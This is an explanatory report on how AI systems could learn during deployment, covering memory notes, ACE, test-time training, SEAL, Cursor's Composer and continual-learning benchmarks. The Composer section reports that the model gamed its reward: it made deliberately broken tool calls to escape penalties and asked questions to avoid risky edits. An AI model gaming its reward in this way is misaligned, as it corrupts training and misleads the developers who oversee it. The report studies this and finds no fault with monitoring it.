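SFT, RL and self-distillation normally change a model's weights before its developer releases it. Suppose a model used as an office assistant spends Monday figuring out how a company's accounting program handles refunds. Its weights are the same on Tuesday, so it has to figure this out again unless some record of Monday is still available. The harness can store Monday's experience as text and put it back into the context window, or a training program can change the weights while the model is in use.

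### Keeping the whole history in context

The simplest approach is to keep everything in the context window. In a standard language model, each new token can draw on every earlier one, so the model can look up exact details from any point. But reading twice as much text takes about four times as many comparisons between tokens, and the computer has to keep data about every earlier token in fast memory. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that longer contexts are an engineering problem, and that models may do worse on contexts longer than those they were trained on.

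How much experience fits in the context window depends on how it is recorded. Amodei, who was thinking of text, said that a million tokens can be days of human learning. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* estimates that a million tokens cover at most half an hour of computer work recorded as screenshots. At that rate, an eight-hour day would take 16 million tokens, and six months in a job would take about 2 billion.

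### Notes and retrieval

The model can instead write down what seems useful and reread it in the next session. Notes take up little space, but any detail the model left out is lost.

How much notes help also depends on the model. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it reported a test with *Slay the Spire*, a card game in which the player builds a deck while fighting a series of enemies. Access to persistent files improved Fable 5's performance three times as much as it improved that of an older model, Opus 4.8. Fable 5 also reached the final act three times as often. The announcement gives only these ratios, so the gains could have been 30 points and 10, or 3 and 1. The test also doesn't show whether Fable 5 wrote better notes or made better use of them. Having each model play with the other's notes would help separate the two.

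Notes are useless if the model doesn't read them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the same model lists a case in which Claude risked disrupting a meeting without checking its memory, which contained a solution. A model may also rely too much on outdated notes. In *Continual Learning Bench* (2026), Parth Asawa, a Berkeley doctoral student who leads work on a benchmark of the same name, suggests that a model may be so confident in its existing notes that it adapts less easily to new information. Asawa offers this as an untested intuition.

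Once the notes are too long to reread, the harness can retrieve only the relevant ones. In a common design, a network turns each note and the current request into a vector, and the software fetches the notes whose vectors are most similar to the request's, much as CLIP matches captions to pictures. This keeps the context short however many notes there are, but any note the search misses never reaches the model. If a task depends on four notes and the search finds each of them 90% of the time, independently, it finds all four 66% of the time.

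### ACE: a playbook that grows

Some systems have the model rewrite all its notes after every task, which can make it less accurate. In *Agentic Context Engineering*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe a run in which the notes had grown to 18,282 tokens and the model's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model rewrote the notes as a 122-token summary, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it had reached with no notes. They call this context collapse.

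Their own method, ACE, never rewrites the whole text. It keeps a playbook, a list of short entries such as a strategy or a common mistake, each with counters for how often it has helped or misled. One model plays three roles:

1. The Generator attempts a task and marks which entries were useful or misleading.
2. The Reflector examines the attempt and works out what to learn from it.
3. The Curator turns these lessons into a few new or corrected entries, which ordinary software then merges into the playbook.

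*DeepEdu-F* (2026) writes this as

Pₜ₊₁ = Apply(Pₜ, Δₜ), φₜ₊₁ = φₜ

where P is the playbook, Δ is the set of edits and φ is the model's weights, which do not change.

Zhang and colleagues tested ACE with the open model DeepSeek-V3.1. AppWorld is a set of agent tasks in simulated apps such as email. In FiNER, the model labels items in financial documents, and in Formula, it does financial calculations. The table gives scores in percent.

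| How the playbook was built | AppWorld | FiNER | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| No playbook | 42.4 | 70.7 | 67.5 |
| On training tasks, with correct answers | 59.4 | 78.3 | 85.5 |
| On training tasks, without answers | 57.2 | 71.1 | 83.0 |
| During the test, without answers | 56.1 | 67.3 | 78.5 |

The last row is closest to learning in use. In that setting, ACE worked well on AppWorld, where the agent writes code and can see whether it runs. On FiNER, the model got no signal when a label was wrong, and it did worse with the playbook than without one. Learning from experience therefore depends on feedback as well as memory.

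A long playbook also makes every request longer. Software can reduce the cost by caching the processed form of text that many requests share. In a test with GPT-5.1, 91.8% of the input tokens came from the cache, which cut the input bill by 82.6%. The saving would probably be smaller for a playbook that changes after every task, because the software has to reprocess the text that follows each edit.

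ACE is meant to merge duplicate entries, but *Counterfactual Distillation* (2026) reports that the published code only adds entries and does not prune them effectively. The researchers in that study had to cap the playbook at 100 entries. *DeepEdu-F* also notes that ACE does not settle which entries the model should see as the playbook grows, which brings back the problem of retrieval.

### Test-time training

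Test-time training updates some of a model's weights as it processes its input. For each stretch of text, the model predicts every next token, as in pretraining, and a training step adjusts those weights to reduce the prediction error. The weights now store information about earlier text, so the model no longer has to look back at all of it.

Ordinary training does not prepare a model for such updates. Suppose a model's output is the product of two weights, u · v, and the right output is +1 throughout half of all documents and −1 throughout the rest. The model has no input that distinguishes the two kinds, so ordinary training brings the output to 0. The weights (0, 0) and (0, 1) both give this output, so they have the same loss. If the next document is of the +1 kind, one update with a step size of 1 changes (0, 1) to (1, 1), which gives the right output. The same update leaves (0, 0) unchanged,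 because each weight's gradient is proportional to the other weight, which is zero.

Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, therefore added an outer training stage. It runs the inner updates on each training text, measures the loss along the way, and adjusts the *initial* weights to lower that loss. In the example, this would favour (0, 1). In a small experiment with networks that had no attention, inner updates alone barely helped. Adding the outer stage made the networks perform almost as well as one with full attention, which can look back at the whole text.

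The main model had 3 billion weights. It could attend to only about the previous 8,000 tokens and updated itself after every 1,000. The updates changed one type of layer in the last quarter of the network, and each of these layers was paired with a layer that stayed fixed to protect knowledge from pretraining.

On texts of 128,000 tokens, this model predicted the next token slightly better than a full-attention model and processed the input 2.7 times as fast. But most of the improvement in prediction came from early in the text, and some of it was present before the first update. Tandon and colleagues suggest that the initial weights do better because they need to suit only the next stretch of text, whereas an ordinary model's weights must suit every position. Learning during the text therefore explains only part of the improvement.

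The test-time training model was also poor at remembering details. When Tandon and colleagues hid a number in a text of 128,000 tokens, it found the number 5% of the time, no better than the same kind of model without updates, while the full-attention model found it 86% of the time. The updates seem to retain the general character of a text but not its details. Training was 3.4 times slower than usual on texts of 8,000 tokens, which matters because developers do most of their pretraining on short texts.

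In these tests, the model began each text with the same initial weights, so nothing it learned from one text carried over to the next. The method is therefore a substitute for a long context window that needs less compute. It would not let an assistant use on Tuesday what it learned on Monday unless someone saved the changed weights.

### SEAL: models that write their own training data

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, a method that makes lasting changes to a model's weights. The model reads a passage and writes a list of its implications, called a self-edit. A program fine-tunes a LoRA adapter on this list, and the updated model then answers questions about the passage without seeing it.

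In SEAL, the model first learns to write useful self-edits through reinforcement learning. It writes five for each passage, and SEAL fine-tunes a separate copy of the model on each one and tests the copies. SEAL then trains the model to write more self-edits like the one that worked best. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that a self-edit could in principle be any code that changes the system, but that SEAL allows only training data and training settings.

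The table shows the accuracy of a Qwen model with 7 billion weights, after training on one passage or on 200 together.

| Training text | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and implications, before RL | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and implications written by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| Passage and implications, after RL (SEAL) | 47.0% | 43.8% |

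Training on the passage itself taught the model almost nothing, so the form of the training text matters a great deal. That text could also be improved without RL, by asking the model to rewrite the passage in several ways instead of listing its implications. This gave 49.4% on single passages, and adding RL raised it to 55.6%. SEAL also raised the success rate on simplified ARC puzzles from 20% to 72.5%, but the test used only eight puzzles, all chosen because this kind of training could solve them.

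To measure forgetting, Zweiger and colleagues updated a model on eight passages, one after another, and tested it on all the earlier ones after each update. Its accuracy on earlier passages declined gradually but did not collapse. They used no replay or penalty to protect old knowledge, so self-editing could do better than this. Eight updates is also a short test, because a model meant to learn every day would go through many more.

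SEAL takes a lot of compute because testing one self-edit means fine-tuning a model, which takes 30 to 45 seconds. One round of RL on 50 passages required 750 such tests and took about six hours on two high-end processors. Each passage also needed questions with known answers, which a company's internal documents rarely have.

### Composer: new weights every five hours

At least one company already updates a released model from its users' reactions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how the coding company Cursor trains its model Composer. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions and turns users' responses, such as whether they keep an edit, into rewards. It then adjusts all the model's weights, runs its standard tests on the new version, and releases it if the results are not significantly worse. The cycle takes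 about five hours. For Tab, an earlier model that suggests code, Cursor reported that releasing a version and collecting data for the next training step took 1.5 to 2 hours.

Cursor keeps the cycle short so that nearly all the training data comes from the current version of the model. Such on-policy data helped limit forgetting in the RL experiments, but Jackson and colleagues give no figures on forgetting. When they compared versions on live users, the improved model's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

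Composer also learned to exploit flaws in the reward. The training program used to discard attempts in which the model called a tool incorrectly, so Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail to avoid the penalty. It also began to ask clarifying questions to put off risky edits, because it was not penalized for code it had not written. Cursor noticed through monitoring that Composer was making fewer edits and changed the reward.

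Composer's weights are still fixed between releases and shared among its users, so the model does not learn one company's refund procedure from Monday's session. Jackson and colleagues say they are exploring versions for particular organizations. The start-up Engram wants to go further. In Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, Engram's founders describe putting a team's knowledge directly into the weights and imagine everyone having their own model that is always training.

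### Must the weights change?

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed argue that deployed models must keep learning. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they base this on what they call the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is so much more complex than any model that every model is an approximation and needs updating as it encounters new parts of the world. *The World Is Bigger! a Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* adds that an agent is itself part of the world, so it stays limited however large its capacity. In Sutton's proposed design, outlined in NeurIPS's *The Oak Architecture*, every component learns continually and each weight has its own learned step size.

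The hypothesis is a good argument against relying on frozen knowledge, but it doesn't show that updates must go into the weights, because notes and retrieved documents also update a system's knowledge. Sutton also says that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation. But the experiments by Dohare and colleagues tested whether this method preserves the ability to learn new things, which is a different problem from forgetting old ones.

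In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Patel says he thinks models limited to passing on text files will not do whole jobs as well as people. He imagines a series of students who have never played the saxophone. Each tries it once and leaves notes for the next, and he doubts that anyone could learn to play this way. The example is persuasive for skills that are hard to put into words, such as physical movements or a sense of what an audience likes, but less so for a refund procedure, which a page of instructions can describe completely.

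In their February interview, Patel suggested to Amodei that programming is unusual because the code serves as a written memory, which other work lacks. Amodei replied that a person may need six months to understand a large body of code, whereas a model can read it into its context. He thought broad training and in-context learning might be enough, and said of continual learning, "I think you get most of the way there without it." He added that Anthropic was working on it anyway and had a good chance of solving it within a year or two.

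Others also expect longer context and better notes to be enough. Nathan Lambert, in the newsletter Interconnects, calls continual learning as Patel describes it "a systems problem rather than a learning problem" and argues that better context management should largely solve it. The essay *When Memories Get Good* argues that context and memory "can substitute for weight updates for most practical purposes". A developer could also pass each model's notes to its successor, which would get general skills from ordinary retraining and local knowledge from the notes.

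Asawa expects notes and context to improve for another year or two, but thinks that updating weights will win in the long run. He objects that developers now spend billions of dollars training a model for other purposes, then look for a way to make it learn continually, without knowing whether its weights are suited to this. He would start from scratch, with a first stage that teaches the model how to learn. The outer stage of test-time training is a small example of this idea, and it made a large difference there. On his benchmark, keeping everything in context often beat more elaborate memory systems, but he did not test any system that updates its weights.

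The evidence so far favours keeping facts in context over training them into the weights. Zweiger and colleagues chose their passages because the model could fully understand them in context, yet the best version of SEAL answered only 55.6% of the questions from its weights. The test-time training model also failed to retrieve the hidden numbers that full attention found. Neither experiment tested the kind of skill in Patel's example, where notes should help least.

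### Testing a model that keeps changing

A developer who tests a frozen model knows that its users will get the same weights. If the weights change in use, the test results may no longer apply. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025), a conference keynote, points out that many methods for evaluating and aligning models assume a single static model. Regulators have the same problem, because a rule requiring tests before release has to define which updates count as a release. Patel argues that locking in AI safety regulation now would be a mistake.

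Cursor tests every version, which is feasible for one shared model even at up to 1,750 versions a year. But if a million people each had a model that trained every night, this approach would require testing a million new versions a day.

Frequent tests can also miss a slow decline. Suppose a model passes 80% of 1,000 test tasks. Chance alone typically moves this score by about 1.3 points, so the test cannot detect a loss of 0.1 points. A hundred updates that each cause such a loss would lower the score by 10 points, and at one update every five hours, they would take three weeks. A developer is more likely to notice the decline by comparing each version with a fixed older one as well as with its predecessor.

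A model with frozen weights still needs testing if it keeps notes, because notes also change what it does. ACE's playbook for FiNER, for example, made the model worse. But a person can read a playbook and delete a bad entry. To undo a bad weight update, the developer usually has to return to an earlier version of the model and lose anything useful it has learned since.

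## How do researchers measure whether a system learns from experience?

Researchers chose a different test for each method of learning during use, so the results are hard to compare. Zhang and colleagues tried ACE on simulated apps and financial documents, Zweiger and colleagues asked SEAL about passages it had trained on, and Cursor counted how many of Composer's edits stayed in users' code. Asawa suspects that any three recent papers on continual learning would use almost completely different tests.

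### Why a high score is not evidence of learning

Most benchmarks reset the model before each problem and report the share of problems it solved, so a model that learns nothing from one problem to the next can still score 90%. A score that rises over a series of problems doesn't prove learning either, because the later problems may be easier.

Suppose one system scores 80% on every problem in a series, while another starts at 30% and reaches 70% by the end. The first system has the higher average, but if the problems are equally hard, only the second has learned from experience.

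Combining questions from existing benchmarks into a series does not solve this. Their designers made the questions independent of one another so that a simple average of the results would make sense. Asawa gives the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition, where solving the first problem helps little with the second. If a model did no better at the end of such a series than at the start, nobody could tell whether it had failed to learn or whether the earlier questions had contained nothing useful for the later ones.

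The accuracy table that researchers use for fine-tuning shows whether a model keeps its old skills, but not how much experience it needed to acquire them. ARC-AGI-3 rewards fast learning, but only within one game at a time.

### Continual Learning Bench

In June 2026, Asawa and colleagues released Continual Learning Bench, which has six tasks with a total of 301 problems. The problems in a task come in sequence, and each task has to meet three criteria:

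- *Headroom.* A system should start well below the maximum score, because pretraining cannot have taught it what it needs to know. Otherwise a stronger model would do better without learning more.
- *Shared structure.* The problems have something in common that the system can discover, such as an opponent's strategy.
- *A way to learn.* Earlier problems provide information that helps with later ones, such as error messages or failed tests.

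| Task | Problems | What a system can learn | What raises the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software repairs | 19 | The layout of two codebases and how to run their tests | Fixing the fault in fewer steps |
| Radio monitoring | 90 | Which transmitters exist, including silent ones | Reporting the occupied frequencies accurately |
| Disease studies | 20 | How patients' traits relate to survival | Estimating survival accurately |
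| Database questions | 40 | The layout of the tables and their data formats | Answering correctly with fewer queries |
| Poker | 120 | The fixed strategies of three opponents | Winning more per hand |
| Sales forecasts | 12 | Growth rates and the effect of prices in three shops | Forecasting demand accurately |

Two or three experts in each field checked that the tasks were realistic and that experience should help. The disease task still fits the third criterion poorly, because the agent never finds out how good its estimates were. It can learn only by comparing studies.

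### A database that changes halfway

In the database task, an agent answers 40 questions about Amazon products and their reviews. Ten tables hold data on 50,000 products from each of three categories. The researchers shortened the column names, so that "price" became "prc". They stored prices in cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else, and added misleading columns, such as an outdated average rating.

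The agent may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question. A wrong answer earns nothing, and a correct one earns

reward = 1 − (queries used)/15

One question is how many verified purchases the electronics data contains. An agent that already knows the table and column names needs one query, which gives a score of 0.93. An agent starting from scratch would need two or three, and three queries give a score of 0.80.

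After question 20, the researchers change the database. They add a column of updated electronics prices but keep the old one, so a query that worked before still runs but returns an outdated price. They also split the dates of musical-instrument reviews into separate year and month columns and delete 30% of the original dates. The agent learns that a migration happened and gets feedback when its answers are wrong, but it has to work out which parts of its knowledge still apply.

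### Gain: the difference that memory makes

To separate learning from general ability, Asawa and colleagues run each system twice. In one run it can keep whatever it likes between problems, and in the other they reset it after every problem. The gain is the difference in reward:

gain = r_with − r_without

A problem that is easy for the system is easy in both runs, so its difficulty largely cancels out. Because the tasks have different scales, the researchers then divide the gain by the room left for improvement:

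normalised gain = (r_with − r_without) / (r_max − r_without)

Suppose a system's average score is 0.3 without memory and 0.5 with it, out of a maximum of 1. It gained 0.2 of a possible 0.7, so its normalised gain is about 29%. A stronger system that improves from 0.80 to 0.86 has a similar normalised gain of 30%, although its score rose by only 0.06.

A system can have a high gain because it does very badly without memory. On the disease task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad had the highest gain of the twelve systems tested (0.795) and the lowest total reward (−0.784). Without the notepad, its reward was about −1.58. Asawa and colleagues therefore report reward and cost alongside gain. Their normalised reward compares every system with GPT-5.4 without memory, so a negative value means the system did worse than that baseline.

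An improvement in the final result also doesn't show when memory helped. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) tests agents on a series of machine-learning research tasks and separately measures how earlier experience changes an agent's starting point, exploration and final result.

### Splitting gain into stability and plasticity

Each task has several stages, such as the two halves of the database task or a run of hands against one poker opponent. On the first problem of a new stage, a system has only its older experience to draw on. Asawa and colleagues call the gain on these first problems stability. On the remaining problems, the system has also had some experience of the current stage, and they call the gain there plasticity. Each part counts in proportion to its share of the problems:

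stability = (share of first problems) · (average gain on them) / (r_max − r_without)

plasticity = (share of other problems) · (average gain on them) / (r_max − r_without)

Stability and plasticity add up to the normalised gain. For example, an agent might score 0.3 on every database question without memory and average 0.5 with it. On question 1 it has nothing to remember, so its gain is zero. If its score on question 21, the first after the migration, rises from 0.3 to 0.4, the average gain on these two questions is 0.05. They make up 5% of the task, so stability is 0.05 · 0.05/0.7, or 0.4%. Plasticity is the rest of the normalised gain, 28.2%.

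Even a perfect score on question 21 would raise stability only to 2.5%, so a low figure doesn't mean that an agent forgot what it knew. Comparing the stability of different systems on the same task is more useful. The paper reports a stability of 13.5% for Claude Opus 4.7 on the radio task, but the formula's maximum for three stages in 90 scans is about 4%. The researchers may have weighted the reported figure differently.

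Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad had the highest overall stability. The coding agent Claude Code and systems that kept their whole history in context had the highest plasticity. But ACE and GPT-5.4 with its whole history in context had almost no stability, so nearly all their gain came from repeating the same stage.

### Which systems learned most?

The table shows eight of the twelve systems, with 95% error ranges. Mem0 extracts facts from earlier problems and retrieves the ten most relevant. The cost is for one run through all six tasks.

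| Memory | Model | Normalised gain | Normalised reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history in context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% ± 3.6 | 22.3% ± 4.1 | $30.4 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% ± 5.7 | 19.0% ± 7.1 | $38.6 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% ± 5.9 | 15.1% ± 6.4 | $18.3 |
| Whole history in context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% ± 9.1 | 20.1% ± 9.1 | $18.4 |
| Whole history in context | Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.5% ± 4.1 | 10.2% ± 4.4 | $49.6 |
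| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% ± 3.4 | 3.5% ± 5.7 | $31.5 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% ± 2.5 | 4.6% ± 2.7 | $62.8 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% ± 3.0 | 8.0% ± 3.3 | $14.3 |

The best system, which simply kept its whole history in context, closed about a quarter of the gap between its score without memory and the maximum. ACE, which adds short lessons to a playbook, cost about twice as much and gained a third as much, though with a different model. A fairer comparison is with GPT-5.4 using its whole history, which gained 20.1% for less than a third of ACE's cost.

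Asawa and colleagues' conclusion that keeping the whole history works better than dedicated memory systems holds for only some of the systems and models they tested. Keeping the whole history worked better than ACE, and better than the notepad with Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. But with Gemini 3.1 Pro, the notepad gained more than the whole history (9.4% compared with 6.2%), and with GPT-5.4, Mem0 gained as much as the whole history at the same cost.

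Results varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. Claude Code raised its average reward on the database questions from 0.21 to 0.55, a normalised gain of 44%. In sales forecasting, Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad raised its total from 4.3 to 10.1 out of 12. But in poker, the same notepad cut Sonnet's winnings from 317 to 115 big blinds (a unit of betting). Outdated notes about a previous opponent could explain the drop, but the published results don't identify the cause. No system learned much from the disease studies.

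A gain can also come more from avoiding failures than from steady improvement. Without memory, Sonnet 4.6 often scored zero on database questions. With its history in context, it did so less often, which accounts for much of its gain on the database task.

### Old beliefs and overreactions

Asawa and colleagues often saw agents keep early, incorrect beliefs even after feedback that their answers were wrong. In the database task, such an agent would keep writing queries for the old layout after the migration.

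Agents also overreacted to the latest result. In one sales forecast, an agent decided that it had predicted too many sales of king-size bed frames in New York and lowered its forecast to about 228 a year for five years. The next score was 0.936, hardly different from the previous 0.945, but the agent decided that it had predicted too few. In its new forecast, annual sales rose from 321 to 580 over five years, or about 16% a year. A person would probably have chosen a forecast between the two.

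Other agents had useful experience and did not apply it. By the fifteenth disease study, one agent had seen several studies that recorded family history, education and memory tests. The new study did not record them. The agent had to estimate survival for 36 groups of patients, 28 of which depended on the missing information. It decided that these 28 groups belonged to "a different study schema", gave them all the same estimate and scored 0.005. The researchers class this as a failure of plasticity, but it seems closer to a failure of stability because the agent did not use old evidence.

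### Limits of the benchmark

The tasks have between 12 and 120 problems, far fewer than a person faces in a year at work. Keeping everything in context might work less well over thousands of problems. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) covers a longer series of office tasks, with 16,125 grading criteria. Like Continual Learning Bench, it has so far been used to test only models with fixed weights, so neither benchmark can yet show whether updating a model's weights works better than having it keep notes.

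The error ranges are wide enough that the order of the top five systems in the table could be due to chance, and they are probably still too narrow. Most systems did five runs with memory, but Asawa and colleagues measured the score without memory only once for each system and task, so the ranges leave out random variation in that score. In poker, GPT-5.4 won between 81 and 142 big blinds without memory, depending on which of four memory systems the researchers had switched off. Some of this spread may come from differences in the software, but most of the gains in poker were smaller than the spread. *Reliable Knowledge Acquisition for Continual Learning Agents* (2026) instead averages five runs without memory and uses that average for every method tested with the same model.

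The maximum scores are also unattainable. A perfect score on the database task requires answering every question without making any queries, which nobody could do when a question requires counting. The normalised gain therefore understates how much of the possible learning a system achieved. Human scores would be a better standard, and Snorkel AI, which helped build the benchmark, is collecting them for some tasks.

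In *Routed Continual Learning*, Philip, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2026) found two flaws in the original software. In the repair task, the agent could look up later fixes in the project's history, and its workspace already contained the tests that were supposed to be hidden. In the sales task, files that the agent saved stayed available for later forecasts. These files are also a form of memory, so some of the large gains in sales forecasting may have come from them rather than from the notepad or history under test.

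### Later models and mixed tasks

All twelve systems used models from early 2026 or before. The official leaderboard that Asawa and colleagues maintain still listed the same twelve systems in late November 2026, though its figures differ somewhat from the paper's. It lists a gain of 24.1% for both Claude Code and Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history. It also lists a normalised reward of 18.3% for Opus 4.7, compared with 10.2% in the paper.

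Philip and colleagues tested later models in October 2026. They corrected the two flaws, added 97 customer-service problems from a bank, and mixed the problems from all seven tasks in a single sequence, so the new scores can't be compared with the original ones. But the mixed sequence is closer to the work of an office assistant, who might get a database question, then a refund request, then a sales forecast.

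In one setup, the model kept a single history of everything. In another, a language model acting as a router assigned each new problem to an existing group or a new one, and each group had its own history. In the full system, the router also chose one of five kinds of memory for each group, such as a plain history or a statistical model for numerical data. The table gives the average normalised reward, where 1 is the maximum.

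| Model | No memory | One shared history | A history for each group | A chosen memory for each group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | −0.055 | −0.030 | 0.211 | 0.213 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.060 | 0.092 | 0.209 | 0.243 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.130 | 0.168 | 0.387 | 0.464 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.178 | 0.169 | 0.340 | 0.401 |

With one shared history, the normalised gain averaged only 1.5%, and Opus 5 did slightly worse than with no memory. Separate histories raised the gain to 22.2%, and choosing the kind of memory raised it to 28.0%. The original benchmark tested each task separately, which in effect separated the histories for the systems.

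Some of the grouped systems' advantage may come from having more total memory, since each history could hold 100,000 tokens whether it was the only one or one of several. Testing a shared history with the same total capacity would show how much harm the mixing itself does.

The results also show why reward alone is a poor measure of learning. With the full system, Opus 5 scored 0.158 higher than Opus 4.7. But it scored 0.118 higher even without any memory, so about three-quarters of the difference was present without either model learning from the sequence.

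Sorting also helped in a narrower setting. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) tested agents on several families of code-repair problems. Retrieving only lessons from the same family raised average performance from 0.713 to 0.816. In a second experiment, this method beat a shared memory by 0.063 and a fixed memory by 0.055, so the shared memory did slightly worse than the fixed one. Hu, Long and Wang (2026), in *When Continual Learning Moves to Memory*, offer an explanation. Old and new experiences compete for limited room in the context window at retrieval, so the tension between stability and plasticity returns even though the weights never change.

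### AgentCL: controlling how tasks are related

When an agent doesn't improve with experience, either it failed to learn or the earlier tasks were no help with the later ones. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) addresses this ambiguity by comparing two kinds of task sequence. In a compositional sequence, later tasks reuse solutions, evidence or procedures from earlier ones. For example, an agent might first write a function that reads dates, then a program that needs that function to sort a log. A naive sequence is put together without checking that later tasks can reuse anything from earlier ones.

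Researchers tested several memory designs on programming, online research and language problems, including one of their own that filters out unreliable experiences before storage. The designs differed little on naive sequences, but compositional sequences showed clearer differences in how well they picked up new material. On naive sequences and on separate test problems, memory often helped little and sometimes made the agent perform worse.

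*EmbodiedCLBench* (2026) uses a similar design for agents that act in an environment. One agent completes two related basic tasks before attempting a harder one, and the researchers compare its success with that of an agent that attempts only the harder task. This tests whether the agent can combine what it has learned, whereas an agent in Continual Learning Bench can often reuse a fact, such as a column name, unchanged.

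Continual Learning Bench and AgentCL both conclude that researchers must build a task sequence around something reusable for it to test learning, and that memory can hurt performance. AgentCL's controls make it easier to tell whether a sequence offered anything to learn. Continual Learning Bench adds changes that make some of the old knowledge wrong, so it also tests whether an agent discards what no longer holds.

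## Can a model tell when it is out of its depth?

To avoid a confident mistake, a model has to notice that its situation is unfamiliar, estimate how likely its answer is to be right, and decline to answer if the chance is too low. An agent that keeps writing queries for an old database layout has failed at the first step. A model can have one of these abilities without the others. If it is asked how much tax is due on an invoice, noticing an unusual format is not enough to judge whether its answer will be right, because the invoice may still be easy to read, and one in an ordinary format may depend on a tax rule the model never learned. A model that estimates its chances well may still answer every time because its training rewarded guessing.

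### Calibrated confidence and useful confidence

A developer can estimate a model's confidence by asking for it directly, or by asking the model whether its answer is correct and checking the probability it assigns to "yes".

| Model | Confidence | Answers | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 10 | 6 |
| B | 90% | 5 | 5 |
| B | 30% | 5 | 1 |

Calibration error is the gap between confidence and accuracy. To calculate it, group the N answers by confidence and average the gaps, weighting each group g by its number of answers n:

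calibration error = Σ (n_g / N) · |accuracy_g − confidence_g|

Model A has no calibration error because its confidence and accuracy are both 60%. Model B's confidence differs from its accuracy by 10 percentage points in both groups, so its calibration error is 0.10.

Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the chance that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, counting ties as half. Model A's answers all tie, so its AUROC is 0.5, no better than chance. Model B's answers form 6 × 4 = 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has higher confidence in 20 pairs and ties in 4, so the AUROC is (20 + 2)/24, or 0.92.

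The Brier score is the average of (p − y)², where p is the confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. Model A scores 0.24 and model B 0.09. The score depends on both calibration and discrimination:

Brier score = miscalibration − separation + r(1 − r)

Miscalibration is the average squared gap between a group's confidence and its accuracy. Separation is the average squared gap between a group's accuracy and the overall accuracy r. For model B, this gives 0.01 − 0.16 + 0.24 = 0.09. For model A, the first two terms are zero.

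Model A is therefore perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't help its owner choose which answers to check. With model B, the owner can accept the five confident answers and check the rest. A developer could correct model B's calibration by replacing 90% with 100% and 30% with 20%, but no such adjustment would make model A's confidence informative.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) give a more extreme example in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. A model that is always wrong and always 0% confident has no calibration error.

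### Detecting an unfamiliar input

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector gives each input a score and flags the input as unfamiliar if the score is below a threshold. The simplest detectors use a classifier's highest class probability as the score. The classifier computes these probabilities from raw scores, one for each class, but the probabilities depend only on the differences between the raw scores. An input with raw scores of 10 and 8 gets the same probabilities (88% and 12%) as an input with raw scores of 3 and 1, although the second input matches both classes less well. Some detectors therefore use the highest raw score instead.

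A classifier whose only labels are foods must divide all its probability among foods, even for a photograph of a car. CLIP can avoid this if the developer adds captions for things that are not food, but someone has to think of them. The EOE method uses a language model to suggest these captions. *Vision Also You Need* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes MM-OOD, which also uses images. GPT-4 first names broad categories for the familiar classes, and the multimodal model LLaVA suggests labels for things outside those categories. An image generator then draws the suggestion least like the familiar category, and LLaVA receives the image before producing its final outlier labels. For close relatives of a familiar class, such as wolves for dogs, MM-OOD instead gives LLaVA a typical photograph of the familiar class.

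CLIP then compares each new picture with all the labels, and the detector calculates

score = P(best familiar label) − 0.25 · P(best outlier label)

A pizza with probabilities of 0.90 for "pizza" and 0.02 for the best outlier label scores 0.895. A car with 0.05 for its best food label and 0.80 for "vehicle" scores −0.15.

The table shows the percentage of unfamiliar pictures that each detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones. The unfamiliar pictures come from four collections of scenes, textures and wildlife. Both EOE and MM-OOD use LLaVA here, with 12 outlier labels per familiar class.

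| Familiar classes | Highest probability | Highest raw score | EOE | MM-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 13.91 | 3.86 | 3.82 | 3.94 |
| Cars | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Food | 2.95 | 1.93 | 2.22 | 1.12 |
| Pets | 6.01 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Average | 5.84 | 1.59 | 1.65 | 1.43 |

MM-OOD made about half as many errors as EOE on food, but simply using the highest raw score worked better than MM-OOD on pets and slightly better on birds, without a second model. These results do not support the paper's claim that MM-OOD consistently outperforms earlier methods. The tests were also fairly easy, such as telling food from landscapes.

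### What counts as unfamiliar?

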